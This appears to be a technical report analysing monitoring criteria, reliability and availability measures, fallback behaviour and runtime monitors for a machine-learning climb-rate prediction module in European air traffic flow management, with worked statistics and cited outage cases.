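Other checks use more information. Dario and colleagues sort them by what they examine. Some compare the operating conditions with the specified domain, such as a list of permitted aircraft types. Others test for inputs unlike the training data, or for signs of error in the model's output or internal calculations. The team built an example of each for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images were within the range of positions and attitudes specified for the landing, and the team removed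 the rest. Checking new images against the original training set would therefore have given different results from checking them against the specification.

Dario and colleagues also point out that a model can fail on ordinary inputs, and that engineers can rarely identify why. An unusually heavy load would be such a case for the climb network, because none of its inputs shows the load.

Curtain could compare the network's rate with BADA's and reject predictions that differ greatly. This would catch some gross errors, but the network is only useful where it differs from BADA. If BADA gives 1,800 feet per minute and the network gives 2,500, either could be wrong. It would be better to use large differences to select flights for later review than to reject their predictions automatically.

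Another option is to train several networks and reject a prediction when they disagree. Their agreement is limited evidence that a prediction is correct, because they all learn from the same flights and could make the same mistake about a new aircraft type. *GURU* cites research showing that a model's uncertainty estimates become less reliable as its inputs move away from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

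Position reports after take-off provide evidence that doesn't depend on either calculation. If an aircraft climbs at 1,600 feet per minute instead of the predicted 2,400, it will be 1,600 feet below its predicted altitude after two minutes. This evidence comes too late for decisions on ground delays, but it shows that the prediction was wrong even if no user noticed.

### What the published criterion counts

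Krastev's monitoring criterion for integrity uses two measures instead of this comparison. The first is the number of reported and investigated occurrences, over a rolling 12 months, of incorrect output caused by failures or malfunctions of the AI module. The second is the recovery time, from when the technical helpdesk receives a report until the service's output is correct again. Krastev sets no bound for either measure, so no result would show that the service had stopped behaving as specified.

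An error is counted only if someone sees the wrong trajectory, recognises the error and reports it, and an investigator traces it to the AI module. At 300 million trajectories a day, an error rate of one in a million produces 300 wrong trajectories a day, or about 110,000 a year. Many of these will belong to what-if scenarios or be replaced by a newer calculation before anyone looks at them. If users report one in 100,000 of the wrong trajectories, the expected number of reports is about one a year, with a one in three chance of none in a given year.

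The figure also depends on how attentive users are. If they grew used to the network and reported half as many of its errors, the count would halve and integrity would seem to have improved. A campaign to encourage reporting would have the opposite effect.

A rolling total reacts slowly as well. If the service normally produces one report a month and the rate doubles, the expected 12-month total rises from 12 to only 15 after three months. Random variation alone would give the original total a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a rise of three wouldn't stand out.

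The recovery time leaves out the period before the first report. Suppose an airline starts flying a new aircraft type on 1 March and the network mispredicts its climbs from the first day. A flow manager reports the problem on 29 March, and four hours later engineers have moved that type to the fallback. The recorded recovery time is four hours, although the service was wrong for 28 days. In satellite navigation, the time to alert is measured from the start of the error, so it would include those 28 days.

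The words "failures/malfunctions" could exclude even more. A network that runs as designed but predicts the wrong rate for a heavily loaded aircraft hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. If investigators classify such cases as normal forecast error, they will leave out the kind of mistake a learned component is most likely to make. The criterion should count any output outside the tolerance, whatever the cause.

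Reports are still worth collecting because they catch errors with obvious consequences. If the Network Manager fails to send a flight plan to a control centre, the centre will notice when the aircraft arrives. Two aircraft with the same transponder code in one area will also attract attention quickly. Reports can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, such as a display that shows the right trajectory under the wrong flight number. They are much less useful for demand forecasts, because a day when a sector receives 36 aircraft instead of the predicted 40 seems ordinary.

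### Keeping error rates equal across groups of flights

When errors are measured directly, it matters which flights are grouped together, because an overall error rate can hide a group that is predicted badly. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher et al., 2022) presents a method for keeping the error rate of every group at or below the same limit. The work was part of SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme, and supports EUROCONTROL's COAST service for spacing aircraft on final approach.

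COAST has to predict how long an aircraft will take to reach the runway, so that a controller can see what distance corresponds to the required time. The method first trains a model to predict the expected time. It then trains a second model to predict a buffer, a margin added to the first prediction. If f(x) is the prediction for a flight with inputs x, and b(x) is its buffer, the error rate for a group of flights is

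(number of flights with actual value > f(x) + b(x)) ÷ (number of flights in the group).

For a permitted error rate of 2 per cent, the buffer model estimates the 98th percentile of the first model's errors. The buffer varies with the inputs because some flights are less predictable than others. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 seconds for aircraft type A and 6 seconds for type B, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero in both cases. With a common buffer of 5 seconds, the error rate would be 0.6 per cent for type A and 20 per cent for type B. Separate buffers of 4.1 and 12.3 seconds would bring both rates to 2 per cent.

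The team then tests the two models on separate data, using what it calls coverage functions to check whether the error rate stays within the target for each aircraft type, airline, runway and band of wind speed. Where it does, the tool uses the learned models. Elsewhere, it uses a conservative calculation based on average speeds and large buffers, or on the worst behaviour in the aircraft's category if the type is very rare.

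De Petris and colleagues applied the framework to arrivals, departures and wake turbulence, using traffic and weather data from three major European airports. They report that COAST, together with the controllers' spacing tool, can increase landings at peak times by up to 5 per cent in light wind, and by more in strong wind. They publish no table of error rates by group, so readers can't check how equal the rates were. Only the arrivals application went through a second round of tests, which used artificial inputs and a comparison with a physics-based model.

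According to EASA's later account of COAST, a group passes if its measured error rate is below the target, with a small tolerance, and the upper end of the confidence interval is below the target plus a tolerance. For example, if the target is 1 per cent and the upper end may reach 1.5 per cent, a group with 10 errors in 1,000 flights fails. Its measured rate is exactly 1 per cent, but with 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.7 per cent. A group with 20 errors in 2,000 flights passes because the upper limit is about 1.45 per cent. A rare aircraft type therefore stays on the conservative calculation until there is enough evidence to move it. EASA gives examples of aircraft types and airlines that passed and others that failed.

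Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a combination with a high error rate. Suppose an airline and an aircraft type each have 10,000 flights in the data, 200 of which are flights by that airline with that type. If predictions are wrong for 10 per cent of those 200 flights and 0.8 per cent of all the others, the airline and the type each have an overall error rate of 0.98 per cent. Both meet a 1 per cent target, although the error rate for their combination is ten times the target. De Petris and colleagues acknowledge that treating the characteristics as independent is usually unrealistic, and describe the opposite case, in which one badly predicted aircraft type disqualifies an airline's other flights. Testing combinations would solve both problems but leave fewer flights in each group. With 50 types and 100 airlines, a million flights would average only 200 per combination.

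The Network Manager could use the same tests to decide which flights should get the network's climb rate, but it would have to adapt the method. On final approach, extra distance reduces capacity but is safe, so COAST always has a cautious choice. A climb forecast has no cautious choice, because predicting too slow a climb can hide an overload in an upper sector and create a false one below it, and predicting too fast a climb can do the reverse. The limits would therefore have to apply in both directions, and the Network Manager would have to show that BADA predicted the climb better for each group of flights it moved to the fallback.

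De Petris and colleagues also exclude live monitoring from the framework, so a group that passes when tested on last year's flights could exceed its permitted error rate this year without the framework detecting it. EASA expects the company that builds COAST's models into a controller's equipment to add the data recording.

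## Reliability and availability: interruptions, downtime and the fallback calculation

A predicted climb rate can arrive too late or not at all, and a fault in the software that computes it can stop a whole service. Krastev covers these failures under reliability and availability. In ordinary engineering use, reliability describes how long a service runs without failing, and availability is the share of time people can use it. A telephone line that drops every call after ten minutes but reconnects within a second is unreliable but available almost all the time.

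### Similar definitions, different criteria

Krastev defines service reliability as the probability that a service will behave as specified "without failure" for a stated period, and service availability as the probability that it will do so "in a given time interval". But a service that fails during an interval hasn't behaved as specified in that interval, so the two definitions give nearly the same number. Neither includes recovery time, which normally distinguishes availability from reliability.

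Krastev's monitoring criteria for reliability and availability do differ, and they follow the ordinary meanings of the terms. The reliability criterion is the number of unplanned interruptions, normally over a rolling 12 months, and the availability criterion is the number of hours in the same period when those interruptions made the service unavailable. He sets no bound for either. The Network Manager's baseline safety support case has its own criteria for both, which he says remain as defined, so it may contain bounds.

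Counting only unplanned interruptions makes sense for announced maintenance, but it also excludes downtime that engineers schedule to work around a fault. If they schedule a ten-minute restart every night to clear a memory leak, the service is down for 61 hours a year and both criteria still show zero.

### How often and for how long

If failures occur independently at a constant average rate λ, the probability that a service runs for a time t without failing is

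R(t) = e^(−λt).

The mean time between failures is then 1/λ, counting only the time when the service is running. Availability is

A = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime),

which equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to restore the service.

Two services can have the same availability and very different reliability. The table compares a year with a single four-hour outage and a year with 240 one-minute outages, treating each year's count as the true average rate:

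| | One four-hour outage | 240 one-minute outages |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime in the year | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Availability | 99.954% | 99.954% |
| Mean time between failures | about a year | about 36 hours |
| Chance of a day without an interruption | 99.7% | 52% |
| Chance of 30 days without an interruption | 92% | practically zero |

Flow managers planning three hours ahead might hardly notice a one-minute gap, whereas a four-hour outage would leave them without a forecast for much of a working day. Frequent short interruptions do more harm, however, if the system has to rebuild its data after each one. If 240 one-minute failures a year are each followed by ten minutes of recovery, total downtime is 44 hours and availability falls to 99.5 per cent.

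Total hours of downtime also don't reflect how many flights were affected. A one-hour outage might affect 200 flights at 3 a.m. and 2,000 at the morning peak, but it adds the same hour to the total. The Network Manager could report the number of affected flights alongside the hours.

### When an outage ends

ETFMS, the Network Manager's flow management system, failed for several hours on 3 April 2018. The outage began at about 10:30 UTC, according to Crisis24's *Europe* (2018). OPSGROUP's *Europe's slot system is broken* reports that engineers fixed the fault at around 14:00, but that EUROCONTROL put the system back online only at around 18:00, after thorough tests and once it held enough flight plans again. iTnews' *System failure grounds half of European flights* reports that EUROCONTROL reopened access to the system at about 15:20, and that airlines had to refile flight plans filed before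 10:26 because the failure had wiped them out.

The year's availability therefore depends on which of these times ends the outage:

| End of the outage | Downtime | Availability over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed, 14:00 | 3 hours 30 minutes | 99.960% |
| Access reopened, 15:20 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 99.945% |
| Normal operation, 18:00 | 7 hours 30 minutes | 99.914% |

Krastev's criterion doesn't specify which time to use. For users, 18:00 is the most sensible choice, because a repaired system can't forecast demand without flight plans.

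The service was partly available that day. EUROCONTROL ran a contingency plan and cut the capacity of the European network by 10 per cent. It warned that about half of the 29,500 expected flights could be delayed, according to DW's *Thousands of flights delayed in Eurocontrol glitch* (2018). A specification has to state whether hours under a contingency plan count as downtime or are totalled separately as a degraded mode.

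### How little a quiet year proves

A year without interruptions is weak evidence of reliability. If the true rate is λ interruptions a year, the chance of having none in a year is e^(−λ). That chance is 5 per cent when λ is 3.0, so a year without interruptions rules out only rates above about three a year at 95 per cent confidence. To show in the same way that interruptions happen no more than once in ten years, the Network Manager would need 30 years without one, and it would surely have replaced much of the software by then.

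ETFMS outages have been rare. After the 2018 failure, EUROCONTROL said the system had had only one other outage in over 20 years, in 2001 (The Register, *EUROCONTROL outage causes flight delays across Europe*, 2018). Two outages in 20 years is an average of 0.1 a year, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is 0.31 a year, or about one outage every three years.

A 12-month count would therefore have been zero for most of the system's life. If the new module raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 interruptions a year, the chance of a year without interruptions would fall from 90 to 61 per cent, so the most likely count would still be zero even though interruptions had become five times as frequent. A rolling window also changes the reported availability suddenly when an old outage drops out of it. The 2018 outage would have dropped out in April 2019, improving the figure without any change to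 the system.

### Failure rates for software that always gives the same answer

One might object that these formulas suit machines that wear out, not software. A trained network returns the same output every time it receives the same input, and so does most of the code around it. An input that makes the program fail once will make it fail every time, so on this view there is nothing random for a failure rate to describe.

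The standard reply is that the inputs vary. If the software receives r requests a year and a share p of them triggers a fault, the expected failure rate is

λ = r × p.

The rate thus depends on both the software and its traffic. It can rise when airlines add a new aircraft type, even if the code has not changed.

NATS, the main air traffic control provider in the UK, uses a system called FPRSA-R to convert flight plans from EUROCONTROL into a format its own systems can read. From September 2018 the system processed more than 15 million plans without causing a delay. On 28 August 2023 it received a valid plan with a combination of six attributes, involving two waypoints of the same name, that its software couldn't handle. It shut down to avoid passing wrong information to controllers. The backup ran on separate hardware with its own power and data feeds, but it applied the same logic to the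 same plan and shut down too. This took less than 20 seconds, and automatic processing stopped for about six hours.

The day before the failure, the record of 15 million plans would have supported a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 plan in 5 million triggers a failure. At about 3 million plans a year, that still allows up to 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. The failure was therefore consistent with the statistics, even though five good years had given the impression that the service's reliability was established.

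The calculation for two backups would have been badly wrong, however, because it assumes that they fail independently. If that were true and each system failed on 1 plan in 15 million, both would fail on the same plan once in 225 trillion. Systems with identical logic both fail whenever one does, so the actual rate would be 1 in 15 million. EUROCONTROL's fallback is better in this respect because the BADA calculation uses a different method from the network and won't necessarily fail on the same flights.

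The Network Manager computes some 10,000 trajectories per flight, many of them from nearly the same inputs, so a day with 300 million trajectories and no failure is closer to 30,000 independent trials than to 300 million. A single flight can also trigger the same fault repeatedly, and restarting the software won't help while that flight is still waiting for a trajectory. At NATS, engineers restored the service only after the system's manufacturer had isolated the message that FPRSA-R kept receiving.

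A constant failure rate is also only an approximation. Failures are likely to bunch around new software releases and the 28-day cycle of airspace changes, which bring in new code or many new inputs at once. Repairs also change the rate. For example, NATS installed a fix within 21 days, after which that combination of attributes could no longer stop the system. A failure rate for a learned component is therefore most useful when the provider states the software version and traffic it applies to.

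### The missing "error rate" threshold

Both of Krastev's criteria count an interruption only if its cause was "exceedance of a defined 'error rate' threshold for trajectory calculation". That excludes the 2018 outage. According to Carey's *Software Mix-Up Caused Network Outage, Eurocontrol Says*, a mistaken connection between the live system and the tests of new software triggered it. The baseline criteria presumably cover an outage of that kind. But Krastev's criteria also exclude a crash caused by the new module, for example through a memory leak, since it needn't involve a high error rate, so the criteria meant for monitoring the change would miss one of the most direct ways it could stop the service.

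Krastev calls the threshold "defined" but doesn't define it. A usable definition would have to specify:

- what counts as an error, such as a missing trajectory, a rejected climb rate or a climb time outside the tolerance
- whether to divide the errors by requests, trajectories or flights
- the period over which to calculate the rate
- whether the limit applies to the whole service or also to parts of it, such as one airport
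- the limit itself
- what happens when the rate crosses the limit, and what has to happen before normal service resumes.

Whether the threshold can work during operation depends on which type of error it uses. Curtain immediately detects a rate that is missing or has failed the validity check, but a climb time outside the tolerance can be detected only after the flight, which is too late to trigger an interruption.

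Whether errors count as an interruption depends on the period over which the error rate is calculated, as well as on the limit. For example, if a faulty data feed spoils 10 per cent of predictions for two hours on a day with 30,000 evenly spread flights, it causes 250 errors. With a limit of 5 per cent, the service is over the limit for two hours if the rate is calculated hourly, but a daily calculation gives a rate of 0.8 per cent and no interruption is counted.

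Very short periods, by contrast, cause false interruptions. If the true error rate is steady at 4 per cent and the service handles 21 flights a minute, the rate measured each minute will exceed the 5 per cent limit by chance in about one minute in five. A rate measured hourly will still exceed it in about one hour in 25. A provider could avoid most of these false interruptions by requiring the rate to stay above the limit for several periods in a row, but it would then react later to a real increase in errors.

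Krastev's wording on how to respond to a breach is puzzling. If it means that operators shut down ETFMS when the limit is crossed, every flight would lose its forecast because perhaps one in twenty had a bad one. It would usually be better to stop using the network and switch all flights to the fallback calculation. The service would then continue without interruption, and nothing would count towards either criterion.

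### How the fallback hides failures

Suppose a new release of the module contains a damaged table of aircraft types, and from midnight on the module returns an error code for every request. Curtain uses the BADA tables for all 30,000 flights, as Krastev requires. Users receive every trajectory on time, and the service has no interruptions or downtime that day, even though the learned component, which was the whole purpose of the change, contributed to none of the trajectories.

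Krastev's reliability criterion mentions interruptions of a "service component", but that term doesn't include the AI module. In his failure analysis, the service components are functions that users see, such as load and capacity monitoring.

Whether that day counts as a failure depends on the specification. The service has behaved as specified if the specification requires only the accuracy that BADA provides. If it requires the better accuracy expected of the network, a day on BADA is a degraded mode, which Krastev's glossary defines as a reduced level of service caused by an outage or malfunction. EASA says the older calculation keeps the service running in "a less performant mode of operation", which seems to describe a degraded mode, although Krastev found no new degraded modes.

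Relying on the fallback also makes a fault in the BADA calculation more serious. While the module is working, such a fault affects only the flights whose predictions Curtain rejects, but when the module is out of use, the same fault stops every climb and descent prediction. EASA's guidance on the regulation treats a component that has lost its redundancy as one whose behaviour has changed, because its reliability is no longer the same. The guidance calls for an indication of the loss, which none of Krastev's criteria would provide.

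The guidance also suggests monitoring the individual resources when several redundant ones provide a function. The function's availability may be so high that the provider learns little from monitoring it, whereas the individual resources fail much more often, so their availability can be a better indicator. The provider might need decades to detect a problem from a 12-month count of service interruptions, but could detect it within an hour from the share of requests handled by the fallback calculation.

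### Separate figures for the component, the fallback and the service

The Network Manager could report three figures instead of one. The table gives an illustrative day with a million requests for a climb or descent rate:

| Figure | Requests that count as successful | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The module returns a rate in time and Curtain accepts it | 970,000 (97%) |
| Fallback | The BADA calculation can return a usable rate, whether or not Curtain needs it | 999,900 (99.99%) |
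| Service | Curtain obtains a usable rate from one or the other | 999,970 (99.997%) |

"Usable" here means only that a rate exists and passes the checks. Some of these rates will be wrong, and in some of the 30,000 requests that fail at the component, Curtain will have rejected a good prediction.

The fallback's reliability needs to be measured separately because Curtain seldom relies on the fallback, so a fault there could stay hidden until the network fails. Measuring it on every request may add little work, because the network takes the older method's climb rate as an input. The older calculation therefore probably runs for every prediction already, and Curtain would only have to record whether it worked.

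Availability figures for the component and the fallback aren't enough to work out the figure for the service. The probability that a request gets no rate is

P(component fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the component has failed).

If the failures are independent, the second probability equals the fallback's overall failure rate. The figures in the table then give 0.03 × 0.0001 = 0.000003, or 3 requests in a million. But 30 requests went without a rate. The fallback failed on 1 in 1,000 of the 30,000 requests where the component failed, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall. The two methods therefore tend to fail together, and assuming independence would make the estimate too low by a factor of ten. If all 100 fallback failures had coincided with component failures, 100 requests would have gone without a rate.

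This comparison can test for shared causes using only a log of whether each method worked for each request. Engineers could then examine the 30 joint failures, which might all involve a single new aircraft type.

The formula assumes that Curtain itself is running. The module and the fallback share its process, so a crash removes both. If A_host is the availability of that process, the availability of the service is

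A_host × (1 − P(neither method gives a rate)).

With four hours of crash downtime a year, A_host is 99.954 per cent. Joint failures at the rate in the table add the equivalent of another 16 minutes of downtime a year, but would add less than 2 minutes if the methods failed independently. On these figures, preventing crashes would improve availability far more than perfecting the fallback.

### Response time and load

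A correct climb rate that arrives too late is as useless to Curtain as a missing one. Krastev therefore requires engineers to measure how long each prediction takes and to set off an alarm at a defined threshold, but he does not specify the threshold. Applying it to the average time would be a poor choice. If 999 predictions take 1 millisecond and one takes 2 seconds, the average is only 3 milliseconds, but at 100 requests per second a two-second delay would occur about every ten seconds. A limit on the slowest 0.1 per cent of predictions would detect these delays.

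The system averages nearly 3,500 trajectories per second, about 35 times the 100 requests per second that Krastev requires the module to handle. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the requirement is too low.

The average covers the whole system, but the requirement may apply to each profiler, the process in which Curtain runs. In that case, 35 profilers could share the load if each trajectory needed one request. EASA doesn't give the number of profilers.

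But a trajectory may need more than one request, or none. Krastev wants Curtain to send a request whenever it has to build or update a trajectory, which suggests at least one each time. The network predicts the rate for one band of altitude at a time, so a full climb and descent could take 20 predictions, or about 70,000 a second across the system. An aircraft in its final descent would need fewer, because it has no climb left to predict. Curtain could also reuse earlier results when an update, such as a new taxi time, changes few if any of the network's inputs.

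The average also includes what-if scenarios, which may not all run on the live system. Position reports give a rough idea of the live load. Five million reports a day is an average of 58 per second, and a report leads to a new trajectory only if the aircraft has strayed from its computed profile. A limit of 100 would cover that average, but a maximum should be compared with the peak rate. The limit might not cover an hour with twice the average traffic, when up to 116 reports would arrive each second. The requirement would be clearer if it specified the process it applies to, the number of predictions in a request, the peak rate and the permitted delay.

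Delays grow quickly as a system approaches its capacity. Suppose each prediction takes exactly 10 milliseconds, so that one profiler can make 100 a second, and requests arrive at random. In a simple queue, the average time from arrival to answer is 15 milliseconds at 50 requests per second, 55 at 90 and 505 at 99. Because the module runs inside the profiler, the waiting probably happens before the profiler calls it. A timer on the call alone would show 10 milliseconds at all three rates, so the alarm would not go off even when requests waited half a second. The measurement should start when the profiler receives the message that requires a new trajectory.

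The load tests that Krastev requires should cover the hours after an outage as well as a busy day. After the 2018 outage, airlines had to refile their flight plans, and a restarted system may have to rebuild thousands of trajectories at once. If 10,000 flights need 20 predictions each, a module limited to 100 predictions per second would take about 33 minutes, and new requests would keep arriving in that time. Software assurance level 4 also requires evidence of how the module behaves under overload, so a test should exceed the expected peak to show whether the module slows down, returns errors or crashes.

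Slow failures of the module need a separate test. If the module returns an error code immediately, Curtain can switch to BADA with hardly any delay. If Curtain instead waits 50 milliseconds for an answer before switching, a profiler that handles one request at a time can process at most 20 a second. The fallback would work for every flight, but the queue would grow until the service was effectively unavailable. Curtain could prevent this by bypassing the module after, say, ten late answers in a row and retrying it once a minute. Bypassed requests should count against the component's availability, because otherwise the bypass would hide the fault.

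Resource monitoring can give an earlier warning if engineers watch trends as well as limits. A profiler using 60 per cent of its memory may be healthy if the figure has been steady for a month. But if it was using 50 per cent yesterday and 40 per cent the day before, at that rate it will run out in four days, and restarting it at a quiet hour would avoid an interruption. Under Krastev's criteria that restart would be planned and wouldn't count as an interruption, so the Network Manager should record it separately as a fault caught in time.

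## Monitoring criteria: measurements that show the assumptions still hold

A monitoring criterion specifies a measurement and sets in advance the bound beyond which its value would cast doubt on the safety support case. Without such bounds, response times, restart counts and fallback logs are of little use.

### EASA's two-part test

According to EASA, a provider's monitoring criteria should indicate that the assumptions in the safety support case remain valid. They should also be set so that, as long as the monitored properties stay within their bounds, "the service will be behaving as specified".

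If the service stops behaving as specified, at least one measurement must leave its bounds. A reviewer can therefore test a set of criteria by looking for a way that the service could go wrong, or an assumption could fail, while every measurement stays within its bounds. This test doesn't count false alarms, so bounds tight enough to be breached every day would pass it, even though the service couldn't be run that way.

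The provider usually needs two bounds: one taken from the specification, to show whether the service is as promised, and a tighter one taken from normal performance, to show whether an assumption may have failed. For example, suppose an aircraft type has 2,100 flights a week, of which 1 per cent, or 21, normally fall outside the two-minute tolerance. If the specification allows 5 per cent, the limit is 105. A week with 50 such flights would be well within the specification, but something would clearly have changed.

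EASA expects providers to monitor mainly internal parameters, which users may never see. Examples are the error for each aircraft type and the separate availability figures for the network and the fallback. EASA also wants assurance that the monitoring is suitable, so the provider has to support its choice of criteria with evidence, as it does for the rest of the argument.

For machine learning, EASA adds that the developer should decide which data to record and define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. It gives no method for services like the Network Manager's, because guidance outside aircraft certification does not exist yet. Its worked example for the climb-and-descent module reprints Krastev's requirements and assumptions but omits his monitoring criteria.

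EUROCONTROL's *Safety/Monitoring Criteria* (2019), a set of workshop slides, presents this test alongside the one for air traffic services providers. Those providers may track proxies, which are measurable properties on the causal path between a hazard and the harm it does. They have to show that critical proxies remain as predicted and "are no more uncertain". EASA's test for other providers has no condition on uncertainty, but those providers would do well to adopt one. If 20 of 2,000 flights are outside the tolerance, the measured rate is 1 per cent and the true rate is below about 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If position data are missing for all but 100 of those flights, and 1 of the 100 is outside the tolerance, the measured rate is still 1 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 4.7 per cent.

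### Testing the published criteria

Krastev's three criteria cover error reports and repair times, unplanned interruptions, and hours of downtime. None of them has a limit, so EASA's test can't be applied until someone sets limits. For example, the Network Manager could allow two confirmed error reports, one unplanned interruption and four hours of downtime a year.

The earlier example of a new aircraft type with 30 flights a day shows that the service can run without reports, interruptions or downtime and still make wrong forecasts. If the network mispredicts all of these flights and nobody reports the errors because the trajectories look plausible, the service makes 10,950 wrong forecasts in a year.

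The criteria do no better at watching Krastev's own assumptions:

- **Exhausted resources (A-01).** The criteria don't count a crash from lack of memory.
- **Runs of wrong predictions (A-02).** Users might report some of them, but a count of reports doesn't show whether the flights had anything in common.
- **Loss of the fallback calculation (A-03).** While the network is working, users would see almost no effect.

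The earlier assumptions about inputs and traffic, such as stable fuel policies and few rare aircraft types, also have no measurement. A fall in reports could mean fewer errors or less attentive users.

Krastev's requirements already call for some of the missing measurements, including the time each prediction takes and the use of memory, disk and processors. They also call for a validity check, whose rejections Curtain could count. Each of these measurements would become a monitoring criterion once it had a limit, a time window and someone assigned to respond.

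The EUROCONTROL slides raise the related question of whether providers monitor the changed system or only the system. The Network Manager could count ETFMS interruptions in the same way if the AI module didn't exist, so the count provides very little information about the module.

Having too many criteria is also a danger. The slides assume one or two proxies and monitoring requirements per hazard, 15 hazards per change and 15 changes a year. That makes 2,250 to 4,500 over ten years, which the slides round up to about 5,000. They recommend managing the criteria centrally. A provider could also monitor several assumptions with one measurement, such as a comparison of predicted and flown climbs.

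### The argument for relying on monitoring

The case for trusting a service because its measurements are within bounds rests on four premises:

1. The list of assumptions is complete, so the service behaves as specified if they all hold.
2. Each assumption has an observable sign that changes if the assumption fails.
3. If every sign stays within its bound, the assumptions hold closely enough for the service to behave as specified.
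4. Someone notices a breach in time to act on it.

Nobody can be sure the list of conditions is complete, but if the provider compares predicted and flown climbs for every group of flights, an unlisted cause will still show up later as a larger error. The list is still necessary because the comparison comes after the flight and doesn't identify the cause.

**Observable signs.** The Network Manager can't see an airline's fuel policy, so it has to infer a change from a run of errors in one direction across the airline's flights. New engines or a new departure route could produce the same run, so it is enough to raise an alarm but not to identify the cause. This sign doesn't appear when two changes cancel out, such as lighter loads and a slower climb speed. The forecasts remain accurate and the service still meets its specification, but two assumptions have failed, and the forecasts will go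 wrong if either change is reversed.

Providers tend to set each bound separately, but deviations can add up. The assumptions listed earlier allow an extra error of 0.5 minutes in strong winds, a shift of 0.5 minutes after an airspace change and a shift of 1 minute for an airline's policies. On a windy day, one airline's flights from one airport could be two minutes later than predicted even though every measurement is within its bound.

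The effect on the two-minute tolerance can be calculated. Suppose the errors for a group of flights have a bell-shaped distribution around zero, and 1 per cent of flights fall outside the tolerance. The standard deviation is then about 0.78 minutes. If all the climbs become slower by the same amount, the share outside the tolerance rises quickly:

| Shift in climb time | Flights outside the tolerance |
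|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.5 minutes | 2.7% |
| 0.7 minutes | 5% |
| 1 minute | 10% |
| 2 minutes | 50% |

With a specified limit of 5 per cent, the permitted shifts can total at most about 0.7 minutes, but the earlier bounds total two minutes. A bound set without a calculation like this is a guess about how much change the service can tolerate.

How quickly the provider must detect a problem depends on how fast the harm builds up. Comparing a forecast with the flown climb reveals an error too late to help a flow manager who has already delayed aircraft because of it. If the share of wrong forecasts for an aircraft type with 30 flights a day rises from 1 to 10 per cent, detecting the change a week late results in about 19 extra wrong forecasts. A broken data feed can affect 1,250 flights in an hour, so the provider needs to check for invalid inputs within minutes.

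Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, propose monitors on three timescales: the present moment, a window in the recent past and a short projection into the future. They reason that in a well-designed system one wrong prediction can't cause an accident by itself, but a model that keeps failing leaves more time for another fault to occur alongside its own. Krastev excludes this danger in A-02. For flight data, the recent past should mean the last 20 flights of the same aircraft type or from the same airport, because the last 20 flights in the whole network will seldom have much in common. Kaakai and Raffi report test results only for monitoring at the present moment.

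### Four kinds of monitor

**Operating conditions.** The simplest monitor compares current conditions with written limits, such as a list of approved aircraft types or a maximum number of flights a day. Engineers can check these limits line by line. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines measurable limits for a self-parking car, covering light, rain, fog, snow and speed. It then refines them using decision trees, which learn if-then rules from simulated drives.

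The learned rules can combine conditions, so a similar method could exclude a turboprop at flight level 390. Someone still has to review the rules. For one combination of lighting and sun angle, the published rules reject speeds above about 44 km/h but accept speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain stays below a limit, though there is no obvious reason why a faster car would be safer.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A monitor can also look for inputs unlike the training data. EASA considers this relatively simple for tables of values and much harder for images. Even with tables, a crude version produces many false alarms. If it flags the most extreme 1 per cent of values for each of ten independent inputs, it will flag

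1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent

of perfectly ordinary flights, or nearly 2,900 a day. Many might be flights from the Canary Islands, which are at the southern edge of the data but well represented in it. For the climb network, it would make more sense to count how many training flights resemble the current one.

**Anomalous model behaviour.** These monitors check the model's output or internal values for signs of trouble. Dario and colleagues list methods based on internal values, confidence scores, uncertainty estimates and consistency. The climb network returns a rate without a confidence score, so checking consistency is probably the easiest option. If the network predicts 2,200, 2,100, 600 and 1,900 feet per minute for four neighbouring altitude bands, the third value looks wrong. But it could reflect a level at which controllers often stop the climb, so the monitor should compare it with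 past climbs from the same airport.

**Comparison with the flown trajectory** is the only one of the four criteria that measures the prediction error itself. Its weaknesses are the delay and a possibly inaccurate record of what the aircraft flew. EASA's plots take the "actual" climb rate from the current flight model, which ETFMS updates with position reports and recalculates when an aircraft strays from its computed profile. If the aircraft hasn't strayed far enough to trigger a recalculation, part of the recorded profile may still be ETFMS's own calculation, which would make the measured error too small.

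According to Kaakai and Raffi, a monitor shouldn't share a dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. The Network Manager could apply this principle by using separate code to calculate errors from the original position reports.

### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues measured how much the first three kinds of monitor help their runway-finding network. They took the training images that met the specified landing conditions and split them by runway into a training set of 6,410 images of 22 runways and a validation set of 1,458 images of five others. A random split would have put near-copies of the same view in both sets.

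The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 new runways, each showing one runway. The team counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. A box was correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered.

The monitors worked in series. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the specified limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the image is), and rejected values that were extreme relative to the training data. The third examined values from the network's final layer and rejected those outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

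The network was wrong on about 447 images. The counts below come from the published rates:

| Monitor | Wrong results caught | Wrong results missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 102 | 345 | 352 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 91 | 356 | 332 | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 89 | 358 | 146 | 38% |
| All three | 215 | 232 | 688 | 24% |

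Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors, which is why Dario and colleagues emphasise that they complement one another. But they rejected 903 images to do so, and rejecting 903 at random would have caught about 182 errors. The network was wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent with no monitor. The model-behaviour monitor alone reduced the error rate to 18.1 per cent and rejected only 235 images.

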